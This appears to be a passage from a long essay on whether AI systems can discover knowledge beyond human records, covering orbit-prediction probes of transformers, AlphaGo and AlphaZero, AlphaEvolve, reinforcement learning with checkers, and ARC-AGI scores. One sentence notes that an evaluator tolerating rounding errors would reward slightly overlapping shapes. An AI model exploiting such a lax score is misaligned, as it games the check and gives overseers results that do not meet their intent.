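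In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn the mechanics behind them. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets, and turned the coordinates into 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with 109 million adjustable settings to predict the next token. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems it had not been trained on.

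### The inductive bias probe

Accurate predictions don't show how a model makes them, because different methods can give the same answers. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at what the model did with a small amount of new information. A learner that sees only a few examples has to guess the rest, and its inductive bias is its tendency to favour some of the guesses that fit over others. Someone who knows Newtonian mechanics would guess that a new quantity depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which together make up the system's state.

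The probe has four steps:

1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a weighted sum of its components, and calculate it for 100 examples.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on those examples, and have it predict the quantity for other orbits.
3. Repeat this with 100 invented quantities and a fresh copy each time.
4. Compare the predictions for pairs of orbits. If two orbits are in nearly the same state, every copy should give them nearly the same value. If their states differ widely, the values should usually differ.

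For comparison, the researchers ran the same steps on an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state directly. The transformer's results were far from the oracle's. The transformer made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. The force always points from the planet to the sun, and the input included both sets of coordinates, but the predicted forces bore little relation to the true ones. A method that only looked up the two most similar labelled examples did well when given the true state of the system.

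They then fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five random samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies.

| Sample | Formula that best fitted the model's predictions |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
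| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time. Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, so the table is better evidence that the predictions follow no simple law than that the model contains five different laws.

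The test of force strength also has a weakness. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's own mass, but a light planet and a heavy one follow the same orbit around a much heavier star. The coordinates therefore contain almost no information about the planet's mass, whereas the oracle received it directly. The solar-system test avoids this problem because the researchers rescaled the forces within each orbit. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. That model did no better on the probe, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is wrong but does weaken with distance.

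### Boards, lines and language models

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in two simpler settings. In one, models predicted the moves of a walker on a line with two to five positions. In the other, they predicted moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Nearly all the predicted moves were legal, but scores on the probe fell as the line got longer and were worse for Othello.

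The Othello experiment also suggests a reason. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal next moves as the right one. Training on the next move had taught the model little about the board beyond what it needed to work out which moves were legal. Sutton's suspicion that a shortcut can lower the loss nearly as well as the real mechanism seems right in this case.

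Even so, learning to predict moves made all five types of network more accurate on three new tasks that depend on the board, such as judging which side has more pieces. Yet the transformer trained on Othello games scored no better on the probe than an untrained one, so the probe does not measure everything that models learn from prediction.

The researchers also ran a version of the force test on three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Harvard and MIT Study*, a commentary in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the models received the data in their prompts and again produced force laws that bore little resemblance to Newton's. Their training text must have contained Newton's law many times, so a model can absorb recorded knowledge and still fail to use it where it is needed.

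A newer language model, working under different conditions, did produce an explicit law. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), models choose and run experiments in simulated worlds. In one published example, Claude Opus 4.7 could run up to 16 rounds of experiments in a world with gravity. It concluded that the force weakens as 1/r rather than 1/r², and identified this as the two-dimensional counterpart of Newtonian gravity. A single example doesn't show how often models succeed, and the model matched its measurements to mathematics it already knew.

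### Was prediction to blame?

The Algorithmic Bridge objects that a network with 109 million parameters is about 10,000 times smaller than the largest language models, and that abilities missing at one size may appear at another. This is a reasonable caution against extending the result to all AI systems, but later work suggests that size wasn't the main problem.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had turned positions into tokens, which was to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins and give each bin its own token. Neighbouring bins represent almost the same position, but their tokens start training with unrelated random numbers inside the model, so it has to learn that they are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the released model had learned this only roughly. When they read the positions back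 from its tokens, a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A model that can't place two bodies accurately will struggle to calculate the distance between them, and so the force, which depends on the square of that distance. On this account, the original model failed to match Kepler's description of orbits as well as Newton's law of gravity.

Liu and colleagues then gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the past positions during training so that it would learn to recover from its own errors. When the model received 100 past positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.998 (where 1 is perfect), but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When they gave it only the latest two positions, the result reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

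The reason for the switch lies in how Newtonian motion works. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A model that sees only two positions already has the first two terms, so all it has to work out is the acceleration. A model that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

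This is a real success for a model trained only to predict, but it falls short of recovering the law. Liu and colleagues found the force because they knew what to look for, and they point out that the network doesn't output Newton's equations. Limiting the model to two positions also builds in a fact about Newtonian physics. The method depends on every simulated star having the same mass, because a model can't infer the mass from two positions, and in Vafa and colleagues' simulations the mass varied. An earlier network did yield Newton's law of gravitation from thirty years of real solar-system data, but its designers had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion.

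In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the tokens and next-token prediction but added physical guidance during training. Some of their models also predicted positions relative to the star. After fine-tuning on 25 true forces per orbit, the plain model's predicted forces had an average cosine of 0.337 with the true directions, where 1 would be exact agreement. The best variant reached 0.544, equivalent to pointing about 57 degrees away from the star, though that figure comes from a single pretraining run. Forecasts improved much more. However, the variant with the most accurate forecasts conserved angular momentum, which stays constant in a real orbit, less well than a variant with three times its forecasting error.

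The failure that Vafa and colleagues found therefore came mostly from their setup. Liu and colleagues also trained models only to predict, and their models calculated either ellipses or forces depending on the inputs. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) argues that every learner needs some inductive bias, so the only choice is which one. But relying on prediction still carries a risk. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model that fitted ellipses made better forecasts, so anyone choosing between the two on accuracy would have discarded the Newtonian one.

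The training data also gave the model little to learn beyond Kepler's laws. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse. Real orbits deviate slightly from ellipses, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846 by working out what was disturbing Uranus. The training data had no such deviations from which a model could infer an unseen planet. Training on many kinds of physical data at once might reward learning a common law more strongly, but none of these experiments tried it.

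### From equations to predictions

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, see the same split across AI's contributions to physics. In their sketch, people first predicted patterns, as Mayan astronomers did with eclipses, then found formulas that fitted the data, as Kepler did, and finally built theories such as relativity from general principles. They think AI is moving in the opposite direction. Early programs such as BACON, Eureqa and SINDy searched data for explicit equations. The most prominent recent systems, including AlphaFold for protein structures, GraphCast for weather and GNoME for materials, predict accurately without producing explicit equations. They attribute the shift to what researchers have found useful and don't claim it is inevitable.

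The examples Shalyt and colleagues give support the trend only in part. They picked the most visible successes and did not count the rest. The older approach of finding equations also looks less impressive when judged by novelty. AI Feynman, one of the systems they cite, recovered formulas already printed in a famous set of physics lectures, whereas AlphaFold predicted structures that nobody had measured. Weather is a poor example of a missing theory, since physicists already have the equations of fluid flow and GraphCast is useful as a substitute for solving them. Proteins may have no compact law to find. Shalyt and colleagues allow for this, and say that where processes at different scales can't be separated, accurate prediction without an explanation may be the best anyone can do.

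AI systems also produce explicit formulas. Shalyt and colleagues mention one for the concentration of dark matter and others for scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate the outcomes of particle collisions. Anthropic (2026) describes a case involving a model from its competitor OpenAI. Physicists had worked out amplitudes by hand for small numbers of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, but the expressions quickly became enormous as the number of gluons grew. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, spotted a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model derived the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. People chose the problem and supplied the first cases, but the model went from those cases to a general formula, much as Kepler did.

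Shalyt and colleagues make a stronger case about new frameworks. They know of no AI system that has successfully introduced a new principle or mathematical language into physics, a standard close to the one Wolf set. They attribute this to the difficulty of judging which ideas are worth years of effort, not to a lack of creativity, because they think novel ideas are easy to produce. Physicists rarely write down how they make that judgement, so models have little text from which to learn it. If that is right, the obstacle is knowledge that people never recorded. They suggest testing whether a system can find simple laws in an invented world, or rediscover relativity after training on data that exclude it.

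## Systems that learn from a checker: Go, AlphaEvolve and reasoning models

In some fields, a program can find out which ideas are good by testing them, without having to learn this from text. In the board game Go, for example, the rules determine who has won, so a program can try a move that appears in no recorded game, play on, and find out whether it won. The rules serve as a checker, and each result is information that did not exist until the program played the game.

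### AlphaGo and move 37

Google DeepMind first trained its Go program, AlphaGo, to imitate expert players. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a network trained to predict experts' moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server. In positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the expert's move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best result from other research groups.

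The researchers then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself. Training made moves from games it won more likely and moves from games it lost less likely. The trained copy beat the original imitator in more than 80 per cent of their games.

AlphaGo also needed a way to judge who was ahead in the middle of a game, and records of human games were not enough to train it to do this. A network trained on positions from human games memorised how those games had ended. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues replaced the human games with 30 million positions, each from a different game the program had played against itself. The retrained network's error was 0.234 on new positions and almost the same on the positions it was trained on.

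During a match, AlphaGo combines these parts in a search that follows many possible continuations. At each step the search explores the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

P is the probability the imitating network assigned to the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and Q is the average result of the continuations from it. Suppose the network gives an obvious move a probability of 0.5 and a strange one 0.0001. The obvious move starts with a bonus 5,000 times as large. After 4,999 tries, its bonus equals that of the strange move if the strange move is still untried. As the bonuses shrink, Q matters more, and the search can choose a move that few people would consider, provided its continuations turn out well.

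A later version of AlphaGo, built on similar lines, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. In the second game, AlphaGo played what is now known as move 37. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. According to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo.

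A program that always played the most likely human move would never have chosen move 37. Most moves that experts avoid are bad, though, so being unlikely didn't make it good. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, according to Google, and it won him that game. AlphaGo learned to imitate experts, but it also used games against itself to estimate which unlikely moves lead to a win.

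AlphaGo still relied heavily on human knowledge. Silver and colleagues found that the network trained to imitate human moves guided the search better than the stronger network trained by self-play. They suggested that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. AlphaGo therefore doesn't show how much a system could do without the human games.

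### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started a network from random settings and gave it only the rules. For every move, the network guided a search of 1,600 simulated continuations. The search usually found better moves than the network alone, because it evaluated the positions that could follow. The researchers then trained the network to reproduce the search's move probabilities and predict the winner, and used the improved network to guide the next round of searches.

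Apart from a small term that discourages extreme settings, the training minimised

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's forecast of that result, π is the probability the search gave each move, and p is the probability the network gave it. The second term has the same form as the loss that trains a language model, but the target is the move the search preferred instead of the next word a person wrote. AlphaGo Zero is also trained to predict, so whether such training confines a system to what people have done depends on where the targets come from.

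AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. That network predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day of training.

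A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but with human data and hand-designed features. The larger version had a rating of 5,185, but its network playing without search was rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. A large part of its skill therefore came from using search to work out the consequences of moves during the game. Turing accused philosophers of assuming that working out consequences takes no effort.

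AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences (joseki), then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned "ladders" only late in training, although human beginners meet these long capturing sequences early. The source claim is false of this system unless the rules of Go count as recorded knowledge. The unknown variations were new to history, but they were moves within an existing game, so Wolf's objection about frameworks still applies.

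### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind then applied the method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero reached a superhuman level within 24 hours, again starting from random play and the rules. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts represented in its network, although it had not been trained on human games. This suggests that the program does more than calculate faster than people. If the network developed those concepts without human examples, it might also contain others that no player knew.

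Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for them. They took positions in which AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one line of play to another and recorded the network's internal activity along both. They then looked for a direction v in that activity, using as few of the network's units as possible, such that

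v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity along the preferred line and z⁻ the activity along the rejected one. Such a direction represents something that AlphaZero's plan increases. Reversing the inequality finds things that the plan avoids.

Most such directions could be noise or ordinary chess knowledge, so the researchers filtered them twice. They kept a concept only if another AI program learned to play the relevant positions faster after seeing examples of it. They also compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on games between human grandmasters, and kept concepts carrying information that the human games lacked. The second filter is a reasonable but incomplete test of whether humans already knew a concept, because players may understand plans they rarely get to use.

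In one example, White has an attack on Black's king, and most players would continue by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. The retreat relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to solve positions of this kind, studied examples of AlphaZero's moves, and then tried again. They chose AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. The study compared the players only with their own earlier performance, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. But their comments suggested that they understood AlphaZero's plans, which would be hard to explain if its strength came only from calculation.

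Schut and colleagues say that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles. In Boden's terms, these are new combinations within an existing space. The knowledge also passed from a machine's play to people, the reverse of the direction described in the common claim.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Games have built-in scoring, and in parts of mathematics and programming people can write a program to score solutions that a language model proposes. Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, a system of this kind, in December 2023. One of its tasks was to find large cap sets, which are sets of points, no three on a line, in a grid with three positions along each dimension. A short program can check any proposed set and count its points. The largest cap set previously known in eight dimensions had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

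AlphaEvolve, its more general successor of 2025, works on whole programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure. A person writes instructions, a first program and an evaluator that scores programs. The system prompts a language model with some existing programs to get changes to the code. It runs and scores the changed programs, then adds the best correct ones to a database that supplies programs for later prompts. To avoid refining only one idea, it also keeps programs that differ in length or complexity, or lets separate populations develop side by side.

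The language model's settings stay fixed during this loop, so AlphaEvolve doesn't learn the way AlphaGo Zero does. Its progress accumulates in the database instead. The model proposes changes that are more sensible than random edits because it was trained on a lot of code, and the evaluator scores each one.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

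Saving one multiplication in 49 compounds when a program splits a large matrix into blocks, and those blocks into smaller ones. The number of multiplications for n × n matrices then grows as n^2.792 instead of n^2.807. Mathematicians already knew of methods with much smaller exponents, but those are impractical at any size people use.

Whether 48 was a record depends on what the scheme is for. *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019), which improves on an older method by Waksman, gives a formula that comes to 46 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices. It forms products such as

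(a₁₁ + b₂₁)(a₁₂ + b₁₂)

which mix entries from both matrices. Multiplying this out produces b₂₁a₁₂ where the answer requires a₁₂b₂₁. For ordinary numbers, real or complex, the two are equal. For blocks they generally are not, because the order matters when matrices are multiplied together. The 46-multiplication method therefore works once, on numbers, and can't be repeated on blocks. AlphaEvolve's scheme can.

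So AlphaEvolve improved on Strassen only among schemes that work on blocks, the property that makes his method useful for large matrices. Other methods multiply two small matrices with fewer multiplications, but they don't work on blocks. By June 2025, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) had matched AlphaEvolve's count without complex numbers, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gave a version that loses less precision.

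One celebrated result could be a lucky pick from many attempts. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve more broadly, on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several. The improvements include new bounds for the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction.

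AlphaEvolve's improvements are stronger evidence of novelty than its matches. When it matches the best-known construction, that construction may have been described in the language model's training data, so the match mainly shows that the loop can reach expert level. An improved construction can't be a copy of the one it beats, but it can still be a variation on published ideas, and usually will be in a system that starts from existing programs. On the cruder scale introduced earlier, most of this work consists of new results, and the matrix scheme is a new method that others have reused.

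The approach doesn't depend on one company's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks using openly available models. Because other models get similar results from a similar loop, it is less likely that the results come from something relevant in one company's training data. In 2026, researchers applied AlphaEvolve to engineering, including the encryption project, which speeds up calculations on data that stay encrypted throughout. These successes have created a shortage of suitable problems, which *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* addresses by collecting unsolved problems whose candidate solutions a program can check.

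### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

AlphaEvolve uses its checker after the language model has finished training, whereas developers use one during the training of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, and a program compares the final answer with the correct one or runs the code on tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

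A common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model try each problem several times and compares each try's reward with the group's average. Suppose one of eight tries is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.125, so the correct try scores +0.875 and each wrong one −0.125, before rescaling. Training then makes the correct try more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight tries fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

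This suggests a limit. If the model has to stumble on a correct answer before training can reward it, perhaps reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more dependable. To test this, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries is correct. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each try has an 18 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries, and about an 87 per cent chance in a hundred. In some sense it can solve the problem, although anyone who asked it only once would probably conclude that it can't.

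Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared several families of models before and after reinforcement learning, on problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few tries at each, but the base models overtook them when allowed many. In an invented example, a base model solves one problem in 30 per cent of its tries and another in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent and never solves the second. The trained model does better on a single try, but with hundreds of tries the base model will almost certainly solve both problems.

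| Tries per problem | Base model: average pass rate | After reinforcement learning: average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on a single attempt, but it also removed a solution that the base model could occasionally find. Yue and colleagues also examined how likely the base models were to produce the trained models' reasoning, and concluded that they could already produce it. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model did acquire new patterns of reasoning. On this evidence, the sceptics' view fits reasoning models better than it fits AlphaGo Zero.

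A high pass@k can partly reflect guessing, however. If the answers to a competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a thousand independent random guesses have a 63 per cent chance of including the right one. Guessing is much less of a problem in coding, where a program has to pass its tests. Another limitation is that a score at k = 100 describes the model combined with a checker that can recognise a correct answer among a hundred attempts. Without a checker, someone working on an open problem would have contradictory answers and no reliable way to choose between them.

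Other evidence favours the view that training brings out what is already in the model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites findings that base models already go back over their steps and check their work. It also describes an experiment in which Karan and Du made a base model favour its most likely answers without any training. Their method was similar to the low temperature used with the chess models, but it weighted whole answers instead of single tokens. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, they reported results close to those of GRPO.

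Other results point the other way. *ProRL* (2025), by researchers at the chip company Nvidia, reported that prolonged reinforcement learning produced successes on some tasks where the base model failed however often it tried. Other researchers used artificial tasks in which they could control what the model already knew. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports experiments on the Countdown problem, in which the player must reach a target number by arithmetic on given numbers. For instance, 3, 7, 25 and 50 can make 328 as 50 × 7 − 25 + 3. Pass@k rose substantially after training, which should not happen if training only concentrates the model on answers it could already find.

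*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* also suggests how the two sets of findings fit together. Reinforcement learning improves small steps that the base model can sometimes do, and the improved steps then combine into long solutions that the base model never produced. A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each right 40 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about once in 9,500 tries, so it has only a 1 per cent chance of solving it in a hundred tries. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the whole problem in about 35 per cent of its tries.

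A curriculum offers a way around the missing reward. It is a sequence of training problems that starts with ones the model can sometimes solve and gets harder as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such a sequence can take a model beyond what its base model could do. AlphaGo Zero got this kind of curriculum automatically, because its opponent was always a copy of itself and so about equally strong. A language model needs a person or another program to choose the problems.

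The newest work, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looks at where in an answer the difference arises. It intervenes on a base model as it works through hard competition problems, separating the opening of each answer from the later tokens. Its subtitle attributes the gain to "a few decisions the base model would not make". A few changed decisions could look like minor sharpening when averaged over thousands of tokens and still determine whether the solution works.

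Part of the dispute is over what it means for a base model to lack a solution. A language model that draws from its probabilities gives almost any string of text some tiny chance, so no solution is strictly absent. For discovery, a system has to reach the solution in a practical number of tries. By that measure, the Countdown results and the arithmetic of combined steps show that a reward can add abilities. But Yue and colleagues' results show that the common way of applying a reward often doesn't add them, and can narrow the range of things a model tries. A system searching for something unusual might do better with the less reliable base model and a good checker.

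### The goal, the score and the starting point

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, was once Richard Sutton's doctoral student (The Decoder, *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*). Both see learning from a checker as the way to end AI systems' dependence on human records. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human data will run out and systems will have to learn from their own experience, an argument Sutton later repeated to Patel. They add that data from experience can keep improving as the system does. They agree with the common claim on one point, that new theorems and breakthroughs cannot come from existing human data.

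"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof as its main example from mathematics. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more, about a thousand for every human one, while a proof assistant checked its work. The human proofs still gave it a starting point from which some of its attempts would succeed.

Silver and Sutton argue that if an expert judges a proposed experiment by reading it, the system can't learn to prefer ideas that the expert undervalues, and it becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". If the reward comes from carrying out the experiment, the expert's prejudices don't affect it. Silver and Sutton suggest using exam results to reward a teaching program, or a material's measured strength to reward a program that designs materials. They also argue that an AI trained on the thinking of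 an earlier century could have escaped that century's assumptions only by testing them against the world.

They concede that earlier systems of this kind never moved from games, which have one exact reward, to open-ended problems whose rewards are hard to define. Speed is one obstacle. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. A laboratory that completed one experiment a day would need more than 13,000 years to run that many. A simulator is faster, but the system will also learn the simulator's mistakes.

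Writing a score that measures what its author intends is difficult even in mathematics, where solutions are easy to check. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had failed to specify only when they saw its output. For example, an evaluator for packing problems that tolerates rounding errors will reward shapes that overlap slightly. The experts also supplied a description of the problem and a first program to improve. The ideas in the winning program may be new, but people had decided that the problem was worth solving and what would count as a solution.

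Outside mathematics and programming, a measurement may capture only part of the goal. Silver and Sutton's health assistant could use resting heart rate and hours of sleep as rewards, but someone might do well on both while an illness went unnoticed. They propose adjusting the mix of measurements over time according to the user's satisfaction. That seems sensible, though it brings back a smaller amount of the human judgement that the measurements were meant to replace, now applied to the mix of measurements.

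Hassabis calls the matrix scheme AlphaEvolve's "Move 37 moment", but he applies much the same standard as Wolf to "true original invention". A system would have to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. A program could check part of this by testing whether a proposed game always ends and whether one side has an easy win. People would have to play the game to find out whether it rewards years of study, as they have done with Go for thousands of years.

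## ARC-AGI and the explanation of rapid progress

AlphaGo Zero got better at Go without training on any human games. But most AI systems in use today were first trained on human text, and according to the pace claim, this is why they have improved so fast.

If that is right, models should improve most in the subjects people have written most about. They should also not improve at all on tasks absent from the record, even ones people find easy. And progress should slow as developers run short of unused text.

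The first prediction fits the facts, but they have another possible explanation. Models have become very good at programming, and people have published an enormous amount of code. But a computer can also run a program and test it, so reinforcement learning with a checker would also work well for programming. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI competitions, says in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that today's reasoning models can automate work in a subject if the base model knows enough about it and the subject provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct.

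The second prediction is easier to test because it implies that progress should be close to zero where there are no records. The foundation's ARC-AGI puzzles are close to such a case.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the foundation, set out the idea behind the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks. The measure must account for what the system started with (its priors), what it has practised (its experience) and how far the test differs from that practice.

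Two English speakers might hold equally good conversations in Portuguese, one after ten years of lessons and the other after three months. The second learned far more efficiently, but a test of their Portuguese would not measure that. Chollet argues that with unlimited priors or experience, developers can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but has little or no ability to handle new ones. The pace claim describes AI progress in this way, as increasing experience producing increasing skill.

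### Puzzles and games built to be new

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules rely only on ideas that psychologists think people have from early childhood, such as objects, symmetry and being inside or outside something. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the foundation keeps the puzzles it uses for official scores private.

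The first version, ARC-AGI-1, dates from 2019. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several steps or require the solver to treat shapes as symbols. In an invented puzzle of this kind, a strip along the top of the grid contains a red shape with one hole, a blue shape with two and a green shape with three. Grey shapes with various outlines fill the rest. In the solved examples, each grey shape has taken the colour of the strip shape with the same number of holes. The strip in the new grid has different colours, so a solver who memorised "one hole means red" would fail. People take about five minutes on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

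ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and can press a few keys or click a cell, but gets no instructions and doesn't know the goal. In the game s5i5, for example, clicking certain cells makes coloured parts lengthen, shorten or rotate. The player has to find out which cell does what, and then what the parts are for.

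The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of separate programs for each. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder, and the designers deliberately made them unlike the public ones.

The foundation says that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed every level. A typical person may not complete them all.

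An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many moves a player needs, compared with people seeing the game for the first time:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 moves and a model takes 20, the model gets 25 per cent for that level. If it takes 50, it gets 4 per cent, which is the minimum for completing a level because the foundation stops a run at five times the human number. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the easy first level is worth one-fifteenth of the total. A model that completed only the first level of each such game, at the slowest pace allowed, would therefore score 0.04/15, or about 0.3 per cent.

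### Five flat years, then a steep rise

The second prediction held up well for several years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20 per cent until 2024, while language models trained on more and more text got better at most other tasks. Base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

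The gains came when systems began to adapt to each puzzle. In the foundation's 2024 competition, test-time training raised the best score to 53.5 per cent by adjusting a model's settings on each puzzle's own examples before it answered. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models instead wrote out long chains of reasoning. ARC-AGI-2 set progress back only briefly. Leading reasoning models scored about 3 per cent on it in the spring of 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a verified score of 90.4 per cent in July 2026 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

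Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The table shows results on games that the foundation keeps private. A harness is the software that sends each new grid to the model and passes the model's move back to the game.

| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
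| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

(The March figure comes from a revised version of *ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave 0.37 per cent as the best score at launch, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.)

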